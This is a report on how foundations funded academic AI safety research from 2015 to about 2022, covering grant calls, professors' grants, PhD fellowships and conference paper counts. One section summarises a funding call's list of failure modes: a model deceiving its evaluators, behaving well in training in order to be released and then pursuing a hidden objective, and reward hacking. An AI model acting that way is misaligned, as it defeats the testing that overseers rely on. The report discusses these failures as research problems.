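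The staff were less enthusiastic about two other groups of grants. Eight grants had gone to people or organisations in the effective altruism community who would have been somewhat likely to do similar work anyway. Six had gone to policy and strategy projects that Open Philanthropy would probably not have chosen to fund, and at least some of these would probably have gone ahead without the call.

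To see what their contribution had achieved, Open Philanthropy's staff looked at the projects, about eight in all, that had ranked too low for a grant when it decided to add money. Judging by the grantees' first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. This suggests that the panel had not run out of good proposals at $6 million. But it isn't a clean measure of what the grant changed, because the institute might have funded some of the eight without the grant by making the other grants smaller.

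The institute counted 43 peer-reviewed papers by grantees and 87 workshops that they had organised or taken part in. Open Philanthropy cited these figures only to give a rough idea of how many researchers had come across AI safety. They are a weak measure of added research, since an established professor publishes papers every year with or without a particular grant, and speaking at someone else's workshop counts as much as organising one. The staff picked out one workshop as useful for building the field, which Jacob Steinhardt ran at the 2016 ICML conference with support from the grant.

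They were also surprised by how cheap many of the projects were, at around $60,000 a year, less than they expected one graduate student to cost. The advice to finalists probably explains part of this. Some applicants had also complained that the institute lowered the average grant to fund more projects. Making more small grants introduces more professors to the subject, but few of them can hire anyone to work on it.

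The payment schedule made hiring harder still. Because of how the institute held its money, a three-year award was paid as three one-year grants. Each year a committee decided whether to renew the award and could cut or increase the amount. A professor who wanted to take on a PhD student therefore could not show the university that funding for the second and third years was guaranteed. Grantees told Open Philanthropy that proper multi-year grants would make it easier to plan work and hiring.

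The call may have had its largest effects through government money, though the evidence is thin. An NSF programme director contacted Russell, partly because of the 2015 open letter, and Russell argued for language similar to the institute's in an NSF call for proposals on systems that monitor and assess themselves. Open Philanthropy did not know whether the NSF's approach was related to the institute's grants. It also thought that a DARPA programme on explainable AI might be related to the interest and press coverage around the grants, but had no specific information linking them. Its staff did conclude from the NSF case that academics such as Russell had somewhat more influence over government calls than they had expected. This matters to a small funder because one paragraph in an agency's call can direct more money than the funder has.

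### Relabelling

After a year and a half of reports, Open Philanthropy had become somewhat more worried about relabelling. This is when researchers describe work they would have done anyway as safety research to win a grant, instead of trying to identify or solve open problems.

The Future of Life Institute anticipated that applicants might repackage fairly mainstream research programmes to suit its call. Its *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) called this "fishing for money" and said the institute would not fund such proposals, or renew them if it had funded them by mistake.

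That rule is hard to enforce. Suppose a group has spent ten years proving that aircraft software never freezes, and now offers to prove the same thing about an AI system that plans routes. The proofs may be excellent, and the group may sincerely believe that they bear on safety. To apply the rule, a reviewer would have to know what the group would have done without the money, and only the group knows that. The 2015 criteria probably made the rule even harder to enforce. Reviewers gave credit for a qualified team and a plan feasible in the time available, and a group that has already started the work does well on both. The call was also broad enough that many existing programmes fitted it without much adjustment.

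A relabelled grant can still be useful. If the group already works on something that safety needs, more money may let it do more, and the professor may meet people at a workshop who suggest a better problem. But if the group does the same work in the same amount, the grant only frees some of the professor's existing money for other uses. The published papers look the same in either case, so the 43 papers cannot show how common relabelling was. Open Philanthropy gave no estimate and mostly avoided naming projects so as not to damage reputations unfairly.

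### A narrower round in 2018

The Future of Life Institute narrowed its second round to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform people on all cognitive tasks. It did so because, according to its *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017), new groups and funders had entered AI safety since 2015 but many of them worked on relatively short-term issues. Applicants whose work did not deal with AGI directly had to explain why it was a necessary step towards making AGI safe. The rule against repackaging stayed the same.

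The round was much smaller. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), 181 teams asked for $47 million and ten received a total of $2 million, again from Musk. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists the winners. The two largest grants, of $276,000 each, went to Allan Dafoe at Yale for research on governing AI and to Marcus Hutter at the Australian National University for a mathematical study of how to control a universal AI. Dorsa Sadigh at Stanford received $250,000 to learn models of people's preferences so that machines could work safely with people. Evans and Stefano Ermon, a Stanford computer scientist, won grants in both rounds. The call required relevance to AGI, which may have kept out some routine engineering, but it still did not define what sort of system an AGI would be.

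### The premise of the 2021 call

Open Philanthropy did say. Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal, who wrote the background section of Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, focused on advanced AI built out of large neural networks. One way to give such a system good objectives would be to train it on people's judgments, as RLHF does. Beckstead and Bergal described four ways in which this could fail:

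- **Inadequate feedback.** The system does things whose consequences are too hard or too slow for people to evaluate. For example, a reader may be unable to tell whether a long plan for a company will work.
- **Deceiving the evaluators.** The system has learned a bad objective and understands the people who judge it. It deliberately does things that look good to them but have consequences they would not want.
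- **Competent misgeneralisation.** The feedback is good and the system behaves well throughout training. In a new situation it keeps its abilities but pursues an objective that nobody intended.
- **Deceptive misgeneralisation.** The system behaves well in training in order to be released, and then pursues its real objective.

In the two cases of deception, testing becomes less informative as the system becomes more capable, because the system works against its testers. Beckstead and Bergal cited Nick Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* that a friendly and an unfriendly AI would both behave nicely while confined.

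### Four directions

The call invited proposals in four research directions. In one, measuring and forecasting risks, researchers would look for reward hacking, misgeneralisation and unexpected new abilities in existing models, and study how these change as models improve. The funder hoped the results would show where research was most needed and provide better arguments for worrying about particular risks.

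Projects on enhancing human feedback would find ways to judge work that is too difficult or expensive for people to judge unaided. Ajeya Cotra, who helped write this part of the call, was especially interested in fine-tuning GPT-3 or a similar model (training it further for a particular purpose). She suggested tasks such as legal advice, medical advice and programming, with non-experts as the raters. A researcher could then test whether a way of helping the raters brought their judgments closer to an expert's, and whether it helped more or less as the amount of human labour grew.

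Interpretability is research into what happens inside a trained model and why it gives the outputs it does. The call invited proposals to trace small parts of a network to algorithms that people can understand, or to explain why a single artificial neuron responds to several unrelated things. Such work might reveal a system's bad objective before the system entered a situation where it would act on that objective.

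The fourth direction was truthful and honest AI. A truthful system avoids saying false things, and an honest one accurately reports what it believes. A model that repeats a popular misconception it has learned may be honest without being truthful. The funder linked this direction to feedback, since people could judge a system's actions better if it accurately told them the consequences. The funder also wanted these systems to perform well on standard tests, because a model that avoids false statements by refusing to answer would be of little use.

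Steinhardt and Evans, who both received grants from the institute in 2015, helped write these directions in the posts that abergal collected. Steinhardt worked on the one about measuring risks and Evans on the one about truthfulness.

### Terms and recipients in 2021

Anyone, including people in companies, could apply for up to $1 million over up to two years. Proposals had to be two to five pages long and explain the steps of the project, what the applicant hoped to learn, and how that would help with the failures described in the background section or otherwise reduce the chance that AI systems seeking power would take control from people. Open Philanthropy advised applicants to spend most of the space on the first two parts but promised to examine the third "critically". It planned to select proposals in two stages and to send follow-up questions to applicants who passed the first, or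 interview them. Grantees had to send a three-page report every six months and another at the end.

The funder also offered to pay for access to language models. Researchers could download smaller models, such as GPT-2 and GPT-J-6B, for free, but OpenAI charged for fine-tuning its larger ones. In 2015 the institute had offered only modest sums for computers and had ruled out expensive computing facilities.

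Before the launch, *Provide feedback on Open Philanthropy's AI alignment RFP* invited readers of the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, to comment on a draft. Open Philanthropy staff were unlikely to change the directions but were open to changing anything else. The lesson from 2015 was to consult the academics who would be applying, and this step followed it only partly, since most readers of the site were already interested in alignment. The draft had a cap of $750,000 and a deadline of 1 December 2021. The final call raised the cap and set the deadline for 10 January 2022, later extended by a week.

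The most recent list from Good Ventures, the foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, names 24 recipients:

| Direction | Recipients |
|---|---|
| Measuring and forecasting risks | David McAllester (Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago), Michael Wellman (Michigan) |
| Enhancing human feedback | Yoav Artzi (Cornell), Samuel Bowman (New York University), Greg Durrett (Texas at Austin), Faramarz Fekri (Georgia Tech), Mohit Iyyer (Massachusetts, Amherst), Daniel Kang (Illinois), Victor Veitch (Chicago) |
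| Interpretability | David Bau (Northeastern), Eugene Belilovsky (Concordia), Yonatan Belinkov (Technion), Ruth Fong (Princeton), Surya Ganguli (Stanford), Roger Grosse (Toronto) |
| Truthful and honest AI | David Blei (Columbia), Peter Clark (Allen Institute for AI), Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Tatsunori Hashimoto (Stanford), He He (New York University), Dan Klein (Berkeley), David Krueger (Cambridge), Colin Raffel (North Carolina) |
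| Other | Chelsea Finn (Stanford) |

The published total has risen since the first list. That list, from Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy, also had 24 names and came to $14,459,002. By March 2024 Open Philanthropy had added Ganguli, Kang and Krueger and raised the total to $15,700,072. In May 2025 it added Belinkov and raised the total to $16,604,737. Every version gives the award date as April 2022, so anyone who reads only the latest one will overestimate what the funder had committed that spring by about $2.1 million. The later versions also leave out four people without an institution who were on the first list, Monte MacDiarmid, Kevin Wang, Gabriel Recchia and James Payor, so the programme looks more purely academic than it was.

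### What changed between the calls

| | Future of Life Institute, 2015 | Open Philanthropy, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Computer science, law, ethics, economics, policy, education | Four directions in alignment, all using deep learning |
| Eligibility | Anyone, through a non-profit institution | Anyone, including people in companies |
| Full proposal | Up to 15 pages | 2 to 5 pages |
| Review | Outside experts, then a panel | Two stages run by the funder |
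| Project grant | About $100,000 to $500,000 announced | Up to $1 million |
| Length | Up to three years, with a decision on renewal each year | Up to two years, without renewal |
| Reports | Yearly | Every six months |

The size of the grants changed most. The 2021 lists do not give individual amounts, but the first list's total averages about $600,000 for each of its 24 names, four times the average for a research project in 2015. Over two years, that is about $300,000 a year, enough for a professor to hire several students, compared with about $50,000 a year for an average 2015 project spread over three years. The 2021 grants were still short by academic standards, since two years is less than half of a typical American PhD. Open Philanthropy said it might invite grantees who did outstanding work to apply for more, and it later gave Northeastern University $562,128 for two more years of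 Bau's research on language models.

Open Philanthropy had also stopped spreading its money across many ideas of what dangerous AI might be. Its 2021 call was limited to deep learning and would have offered little to most of the project leaders who won grants in 2015. The only one of them among the 2021 recipients is Wellman, whose earlier grant was for studying threats that AI poses to the financial system. If advanced AI had come from a technology other than deep learning, a much larger share of the funded work would have been irrelevant to it than in 2015. Open Philanthropy's next large call also kept to specific subjects but included more of them, and its *TAIS RFP Research Areas* (2025) described 21 areas.

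The new terms only partly addressed relabelling. Applicants in 2021 had to connect their project to a particular way training might fail, which is harder than claiming that it would make AI more robust. But the call had also moved closer to what many academics already did. Professors of natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, were working with large language models before Open Philanthropy offered to fund such work, and some already studied why the models said false things. These professors could explain convincingly why a project mattered for alignment and still run much the same experiments as before.

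## Grants to professors and fellowships for doctoral students

Between the two calls, Open Philanthropy mostly chose its academic grantees itself. It gave multi-year grants to professors who already had strong reputations in machine learning, and from 2018 it also paid PhD students directly through a fellowship.

### Percy Liang's grant, step by step

Stanford professor Percy Liang first received a planning grant of $25,000 in March 2017, less than 2% of the eventual grant. According to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Percy Liang Planning Grant*, the money let Liang spend significant time on the process of deciding whether the group should get a much larger sum. In 2015, by contrast, some applicants had doubted that a small award was worth the work of a long proposal.

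Open Philanthropy asked Liang which problems he wanted to work on, why they were important and how he might make progress on them. He planned to begin with some of these four topics: robustness to adversarial attacks, verification of the software behind ML systems, calibration, and supervision in natural language. The last of these means telling a system its goals through dialogue in English or a specially designed language.

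Verification and calibration had been on the 2015 and 2016 problem lists. Supervision in natural language is the closest of the four to how people now instruct chatbots.

Liang expected to make progress that experiments could confirm. He thought the general principles were reasonably likely to help with catastrophic risks from advanced AI, though this would be much harder to evaluate. He believed the work would also clarify how existing research on reliable ML related to those risks, which might draw in more and better researchers. So the funder knew it was paying for something close to an established line of research.

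Two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers reviewed the proposal. Both recommended the grant, although they disagreed with Liang, and with each other, about the value of some parts of the proposal. Open Philanthropy attributed its own disagreements with Liang largely to different intuitions about which directions were promising, and could easily imagine coming to agree with him. Liang had already persuaded Dewey, who investigated the grant, that a line of research Dewey had doubted was likely to be useful.

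Open Philanthropy's staff decided to make the grant without first settling the argument. They left the agenda fairly open and hoped that Liang, the advisers, other grantees and other AI research organisations would resolve the disagreements through discussion over the following years. That was a sensible way to treat a good researcher in a young field, but it left Open Philanthropy without a fixed list of promised results to judge the grant by.

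In May 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,337,600 for Liang's work, spread roughly equally over four years from July 2017. The grant was to support about three graduate students, or about $111,000 per student per year, and Liang planned to spend about 20% of his research time on the work. Unlike the 2015 grantees, whose funding came up for renewal every year, Liang could plan for almost all of a student's PhD.

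Dewey's team planned to speak with Liang in depth roughly every six months, and more informally about once a month if both sides had time. They wanted to know how the research was going, whether the group's views or priorities had changed, and whether the funder could help in other ways. Renewal would depend on the advisers' opinion of the work, Liang's next steps, and how well the programme had brought students into the field. The staff were optimistic, and thought the most likely reason not to renew would be that Liang found alignment research a poor fit for himself or his students.

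Open Philanthropy renewed the grant with $1.5 million over three years. According to Longterm Wiki, which copies the funder's grant records, the renewal came in November 2021, four months after the first grant ended. The yearly amount rose from about $334,000 to $500,000.

By the criteria set in 2017, the renewal suggests that the advisers thought well of the work and that Liang wanted to continue. It is much weaker evidence about the work's results, because Open Philanthropy published no evaluation with the renewal and did not say what the first three students went on to do. A funder might also renew an ordinary grant to keep a leading professor interested in the subject. Liang's group later received another $250,000 to pay for one more engineer on HELM, a project that runs language models through many different tests.

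### Berkeley's share

The largest academic grant of the period went to Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Open Philanthropy helped to launch in 2016. Open Philanthropy's staff had the impression that successful philanthropic efforts to build a field very often involve founding academic centres. They hoped a centre would make it easier for curious researchers to learn about safety and let those already committed spend more time on it. They also knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic as focused as Russell on the risks that worried them. The centre planned to study, among other things, how to infer people's values from their actions and how to give a system goals that contain only partly defined words such as "health".

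This grant is more likely than most to have led to something that would not have happened without it. Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. Most of this money was already committed or soon would be, and Open Philanthropy understood that he would not plan to announce a centre without substantial new funding. He had also applied to the NSF for roughly $7 million to $10 million, but competition was stiff and the result was months away.

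When it made the grant, Open Philanthropy forecast a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's advisers. The grant provided only about $1.1 million a year, so the centre would have needed nearly as much again from other sources to reach $2 million. Russell thought it could eventually spend about $7 million a year.

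A supplement followed in 2019 to support graduate students and postdocs, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*. The 2021 renewal more than doubled the yearly support, to about $2.4 million. The total in Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* dates from an April 2024 update, so the original commitment may have differed.

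Other Berkeley professors received grants. Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan each planned to spend about 20% of their time on a project with four graduate students, according to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* (2017). Pieter Abbeel and Aviv Tamar used their grant to pay PhD students and summer undergraduates to study generative models, which produce new examples resembling their training data, as a way to improve robustness and interpretability. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI safety research (2018)* lists the grant amount. Jacob Steinhardt, who had advised Karnofsky on timelines, received a grant in 2019. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* lists robustness, learning people's values and combining their preferences among the subjects for his students.

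| Recipient | Award | Amount | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | August 2016 | $5,555,550 | 5 years |
| Percy Liang, Stanford | May 2017 | $1,337,600 | 4 years |
| Yoshua Bengio, Joelle Pineau, Doina Precup and colleagues, Montreal | July 2017 | $2,400,000 | 4 years |
| Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, Berkeley | October 2017 | $1,450,016 | 4 years |
| Pieter Abbeel and Aviv Tamar, Berkeley | November 2018 | $1,145,000 | 3 years |
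| Center for Human-Compatible AI, supplement | November 2019 | $200,000 | 2 years |
| Jacob Steinhardt, Berkeley | December 2019 | $1,111,000 | 3 years |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, renewal | 2021 | $11,955,246 | 5 years |
| Percy Liang, renewal | November 2021 | $1,500,000 | 3 years |

### Grants for robustness research

Open Philanthropy also built up a group of grantees in adversarial robustness and the closely related field of ML security, including Dan Boneh at Stanford and his PhD student Florian Tramèr. It called its gift to them "a small nudge" and explained that Tramèr was a very strong student, that it expected excellent security research to be very important for AI safety, and that more funding for such subjects would move the field in a good direction.

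The biggest grant in the group went to Aleksander Madry at MIT. Open Philanthropy described the research as "adversarial robustness as a means to improve AI safety", and used much the same phrase for the other grants without giving further reasons. Unlike with the Liang grant, an outsider cannot tell what these professors would have done without the money. Six of the awards went to early-career researchers, of whom Ludwig Schmidt received the most. The amount for Shibani Santurkar comes from Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — Adversarial Robustness Research (Shibani Santurkar)*, and the amount for Robin Jia comes from Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* (2021).

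| Recipient | Amount | Early-career award |
|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Madry, MIT | $1,430,000 | |
| Ludwig Schmidt, Washington | $730,000 | Yes |
| Wieland Brendel, Tübingen | $590,000 | Yes |
| Shibani Santurkar, Stanford | $330,792 | Yes |
| Dimitris Tsipras, Stanford | $330,792 | Yes |
| Zico Kolter, Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | |
| Dawn Song, Berkeley | $330,000 | |
| David Wagner, Berkeley | $330,000 | |
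| Robin Jia, Southern California | $320,000 | Yes |
| Matthias Hein, Tübingen | $300,000 | |
| Cihang Xie, UC Santa Cruz | $265,000 | Yes |
| Dan Boneh and Florian Tramèr, Stanford | $100,000 | |

All of these grants ran for three years except the gift to Boneh and Tramèr. The most common grant size, about $330,000, came to $110,000 a year, enough to support almost exactly one student at the Liang grant's cost per student. At the same rate, Madry's grant would have supported about four. Open Philanthropy gave Xie a first award in January 2021 and later added $114,000 for two graduate students.

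The grants in both tables total about $32 million. Russell's centre received 55% of this, and Berkeley as a whole received more than two-thirds. Counting professors by grant would overstate how many were involved, because Abbeel and Dragan had their own grants and also belonged to Russell's centre. Open Philanthropy had hoped to interest the wider field, but most of its faculty money went to one university where several professors already worked on AI safety.

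### Mila and Yoshua Bengio

Yoshua Bengio led the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (now Mila), one of the world's leading academic groups in deep learning. In 2023 he became one of the most prominent scientists to warn that people could lose control of AI. If the 2017 grant helped lead him to do so, that influence may have been far more valuable than any paper the grant funded.

Open Philanthropy (2017) chose Bengio mainly because many of the most talented ML researchers spent time in his laboratory before moving to other universities or to companies. The institute was already fairly well funded, but Bengio said he could productively use another $400,000 a year for safety research, and Pineau and Precup, two professors at McGill University, put their figure at $200,000. Open Philanthropy based the size of the grant on how much the professors could use, and gave them the full amount.

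As with Liang, the advisers had reservations about parts of the plan, and Open Philanthropy let Bengio and his students change direction. It would probably not renew the grant if he spent half or more of the money on work it did not find promising. The renewal decision was due in 2020. Open Philanthropy's list of grants under the institute's old name includes no renewal, but its *Mila AI Safety Research* describes a later award of $2 million over two years.

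Bengio was interested in safety before the grant. In *Diary of a Doomer*, one of his former master's students recalls him saying, after Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, that people worried about AI because they "read too much science fiction". The student objected on the group's mailing list, which led to 66 replies, 11 of them from Bengio. By the time of the grant, he had evidently become less dismissive. In *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter who had found him dismissive three years earlier thought a Future of Life Institute conference had changed his mind. Another gave much of the credit to David Krueger, a student who ran meetings about AI safety at Mila. These are only forum comments, but they place both influences before the grant.

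The larger change came after the four-year grant ended. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio wrote that he had read Russell's book *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019. He understood its argument about misaligned AI intellectually, but still thought that AI research was going well and that the danger was far in the future. He was glad that some people studied safety and was content to continue working on deliberate reasoning.

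When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures, but within a month or two he was increasingly impressed. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in reasoning. He had expected human-level AI to take decades to centuries, and now estimated 5 to 20 years with 90% confidence. He did not mention Open Philanthropy's grant.

None of these accounts links the grant to Bengio's later turn to safety. It may have played some part, for example by keeping students who cared about safety in his laboratory, and Krueger is among the people he thanked for help with the essay. But by his own account he did not redirect his main research during those years, and the performance of two language models finally prompted the change. If philanthropy influenced him at all, it could as plausibly have done so through Russell's book as through the Mila grant. The book's link to philanthropy is weak, though, because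 Russell was warning about AI before Open Philanthropy funded his centre.

### The Open Phil AI Fellowship

The fellowship that Dewey had hoped to start in 2017 made its first awards in May 2018. It was open to current and incoming PhD students in AI and ML. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021), the announcement for the last round, offered a stipend of $40,000 a year, tuition and fees, and $10,000 a year for travel, equipment and other research expenses. Support could last up to five years, with the possibility of renewal. Rutgers GradFund's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists the same yearly amounts for the round that closed in October 2019.

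| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Selection rate | Estimated cost | Average per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | More than 180 | 7 | About 4% | $1,245,000 | $178,000 |
| 2019 | More than 175 | 8 | About 4.5% | $2,325,000 | $291,000 |
| 2020 | More than 380 | 10 | About 2.6% | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 397 | 5 | About 1.3% | $1,300,000 | $260,000 |
| 2022 | Not published | 11 | Unknown | $1,840,000 | $167,000 |

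The official figures for the 2021 class are inconsistent. Open Philanthropy announced four fellows at a cost of about $1,000,000 but named five: Collin Burns, Jared Quincy Davis, Jesse Mu, Meena Jagadeesan and Tan Zhi-Xuan. Good Ventures lists five fellows and $1,300,000, and the table uses these figures because they match the number of names. The $300,000 difference is about what one fellow might cost, so Open Philanthropy probably added a fellow late and did not correct the announcement's opening sentence. The 2018 class has a smaller discrepancy, with a cost of $1,135,000 in Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* (2018). All the costs are estimates that depend on future tuition fees and exchange rates.

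On these figures, 41 people became fellows over five years at a cost of about $9 million. The number of applicants more than doubled between 2019 and 2020, but in 2021 Open Philanthropy chose only half as many fellows as the year before. A shortage of money is unlikely to be the reason, since Open Philanthropy launched a funding call worth more than $14 million that autumn. It seems more likely that the staff found too few applicants who met their standard, though they did not explain the size of the class.

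Funding a fellow did not necessarily cost much less than funding a student through a professor's grant. A fellow's stipend and research money came to $50,000 a year, so if tuition and fees were $40,000, the total would be $90,000. Levine and Dragan's grant works out at about $91,000 per student-year, while Liang's came to $111,000, as calculated above. Those grants also secured a fifth of each professor's research time, although it is unclear how much of the money paid for that. Support cost less in some places. In 2018, Open Philanthropy separately gave two AI researchers scholarships totaling about $159,000 over two years, or roughly $40,000 per student-year.

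Five years of stipend and research money would have cost $250,000 even without tuition, so the averages in the table imply that many fellows received less than five years of support. Some were already well into their PhDs when they won. If each year of support cost $90,000, $9 million would pay for about 100 student-years, or two to three years per fellow. The average for 2022 is also low because another funder shared the cost of five fellows.

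### A broad mandate

Open Philanthropy's AI fellows had "a broad mandate" to judge which research would be most valuable, and did not have to choose a problem from a list (*Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*, 2018). Open Philanthropy chose them for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making the long-term, large-scale effects of AI a central focus of their research. It planned to bring them together once or twice a year to meet each other and other researchers with similar interests.

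For applicants who wanted guidance, Open Philanthropy suggested subjects in three areas: learning what people want when nobody can write it down exactly, robustness, and interpretability. It also encouraged proposals on other topics. The staff warned that their reading list leaned towards recent papers, deep learning and work by researchers they had talked to. The staff wanted excellent people to work out for themselves what would be valuable.

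The early classes were therefore very mixed. Among the 2018 fellows, Felix Berkenkamp was developing ways for robots to explore safely, and Noam Brown had built Libratus, the first AI to beat top professionals at no-limit poker. The 2019 fellows included Smitha Milli, who studied how a machine can learn what people prefer when they behave irrationally. According to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* (2019), they also included Aidan Gomez, who was trying to scale neural networks towards trillions of parameters. Cody Coleman, a 2020 fellow, wanted to make state-of-the-art models cheaper to produce.

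Later fellows described their work more often in terms of alignment. The word "align", in any form, appears in none of the seven biographies from 2018, in only one from each of the next three classes, and in seven of the eleven from 2022. Part of this may be vocabulary, since a student who wrote about "reliable" systems in 2018 might have called the same work alignment four years later. But several of the 2022 fellows had a narrower aim than most of their predecessors. Erik Jenner, for instance, wanted alignment techniques that could scale to arbitrarily powerful AI.

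This freedom makes relabelling almost impossible to define, because students who had not promised to do any particular research could continue an existing project without breaking a commitment. Some students also had other funding, and Bergal's announcement invited them to apply if the programme's mission and community appealed to them. The programme mainly offered these students contact with other people who thought about the same risks.

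At least seven fellows had an adviser who had already received money from the faculty grants described above. Liang advised Aditi Raghunathan and Qian Huang, for example, and Steinhardt advised Dan Hendrycks, Frances Ding and Meena Jagadeesan. This helped with the chicken-and-egg problem that Dewey had described, because these students had both their own funding and a supervisor interested in safety. The overlap also makes the two programmes hard to judge separately. If a fellowship replaced a salary that the professor would have paid, the professor could hire someone else, who would not appear on any list of fellows.

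As Open Philanthropy's programme was coming to an end, the Future of Life Institute began PhD fellowships on almost the same terms, named after Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. They covered five years of tuition and fees, a $40,000 stipend at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada, and a $10,000 research fund. The institute also refunded shortlisted applicants the fees for applying to up to five PhD programmes. The fellowships were narrower in subject than Open Philanthropy's, as applicants had to work on "AI existential safety" as the institute defined it.

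Five of the 2022 Open Phil fellows also won one of these awards: Cynthia Chen, Erik Jenner, Johannes Treutlein, Usman Anwar and Zhijing Jin. Open Philanthropy and the institute each paid half of their costs. Open Philanthropy called them postdoctoral fellows, apparently by mistake, since all five were doing a PhD or about to start one.

### Where fellows went

Some fellows became professors who could take on students of their own, as the plan to build the field over several academic generations required. Raghunathan finished her PhD in 2021, did postdoctoral research at Berkeley and then joined the Carnegie Mellon faculty. She was still there in 2026, when she won a Sloan Research Fellowship, a prize for early-career scientists (Carnegie Mellon University, *Five CMU Faculty Members Named 2026 Sloan Research Fellows*, 2026). Ruth Fong, another 2018 fellow, was at Princeton by April 2022, when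 Good Ventures listed her among the recipients of the 2021 call.

Others went into safety research outside the universities. Ethan Perez became a fellow in 2020 while working on how AI could learn to answer questions that people cannot. By October 2021, he was leading projects on misalignment in language models and planned to hire and supervise four engineers. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — Language Model Misalignment* records a further $425,800 from Open Philanthropy for these projects. In 2022, Hendrycks, from the same class, co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy organisation.

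Still others built more capable models. In 2019, the year he became a fellow, Gomez co-founded Cohere, which develops large language models for businesses. Brown joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on models that reason at length before they answer. Both moves were in line with their earlier interests. When Open Philanthropy chose them, it knew that Gomez had worked at Google Brain and that Brown had made his name with programs that outplayed people at poker.

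These six careers are too few to show what share of the 41 took each path. Job titles are also a poor guide to what people work on, because the companies that build the most capable models employ many safety researchers, and a professor may study safety, capabilities or both. A fellow who joined a company could still have influenced how it handled risks, which was one of the things a broad mandate allowed.

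Even a complete list of the fellows' careers would not show what the fellowship changed. Open Philanthropy looked for excellent students who already cared about the long-term effects of AI. Even without its help, such students were likely to do well and fairly likely to work on safety. Raghunathan, for example, also held a Google PhD fellowship, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Aditi Raghunathan*, and she worked for a professor whose safety research Open Philanthropy was already funding. She might well have had much the same career if she had never applied.

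The fairest comparison would be between recipients and applicants who narrowly missed. The two groups would have had similar records and interests, so a large difference in what they did later would be decent evidence that the funding had an effect. Open Philanthropy's announcements give only the number of applicants, not what the rejected ones did later.

Small classes would make even this comparison uncertain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five of the ten fellows from 2020 went into safety research, and so did three of the ten best unsuccessful applicants. A gap of two people between groups of ten could easily be chance, so the funder couldn't conclude that the fellowship had added two safety researchers for $2.3 million. To get a useful answer, it would have to follow several classes of fellows and top unsuccessful applicants for years, and find out both where they worked and what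 they worked on.

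## How much academic safety research there was

Counting papers gives a better idea of how far safety research spread among other academics than the careers of a few dozen fellows do, but the totals depend heavily on what counts as safety. The three main ML conferences accepted 66 safety papers from 2019 to 2021 by a strict definition, while researchers worldwide published about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022 by a loose one.

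### Accepted papers at three conferences

The strict count comes from *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026). It covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each title and abstract and put the paper in one of four classes:

- AI safety, meaning work on misalignment and the risks of the most advanced systems
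- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

Only papers in the AI safety class count towards the total. The model also assigned each of them to one of 17 subjects and scored how central safety was to it on a seven-point rubric. The researchers published the rubric and the model's reasoning for every safety paper, so anyone can check those decisions.

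| Year | Papers on safety | Safety as a share of the total | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

In 2021, five years after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, about one in 150 papers accepted at the conferences was on safety, a share that had not risen since 2020. More than 97% of the 2,328 safety papers came out after 2021. The steepest rise was between 2023 and 2024, from 101 to 370, while the total number of accepted papers grew by about a third. The yearly totals include papers from companies, so universities alone produced fewer than 66 of the safety papers published through 2021.

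The count is so small that a few misclassifications could change it substantially. If the model had wrongly labelled 0.2% of the other papers from 2021 as safety, those errors would account for 9 of the 31. It could also have missed safety papers whose abstracts don't mention the connection to safety. The researchers describe the boundary between safety and the neighbouring classes as inherently fuzzy.

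The boundary also excludes much of what funders and problem lists had asked for. Truthfulness was one of the four directions in Open Philanthropy's 2021 call, but here it belongs to a separate class. Papers on calibration and anomaly detection probably ended up in that class too, under reliability. The model must also have left out most papers on adversarial robustness, even though it is one of the 17 safety subjects. Hendrycks and colleagues ranked it among the ten most researched topics, and 31 safety papers on all subjects in 2021 are far too few for a topic that popular. Most of the 43 papers by the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grantees probably would not have met the standard either, since only nine papers at three large conferences met it in 2019.

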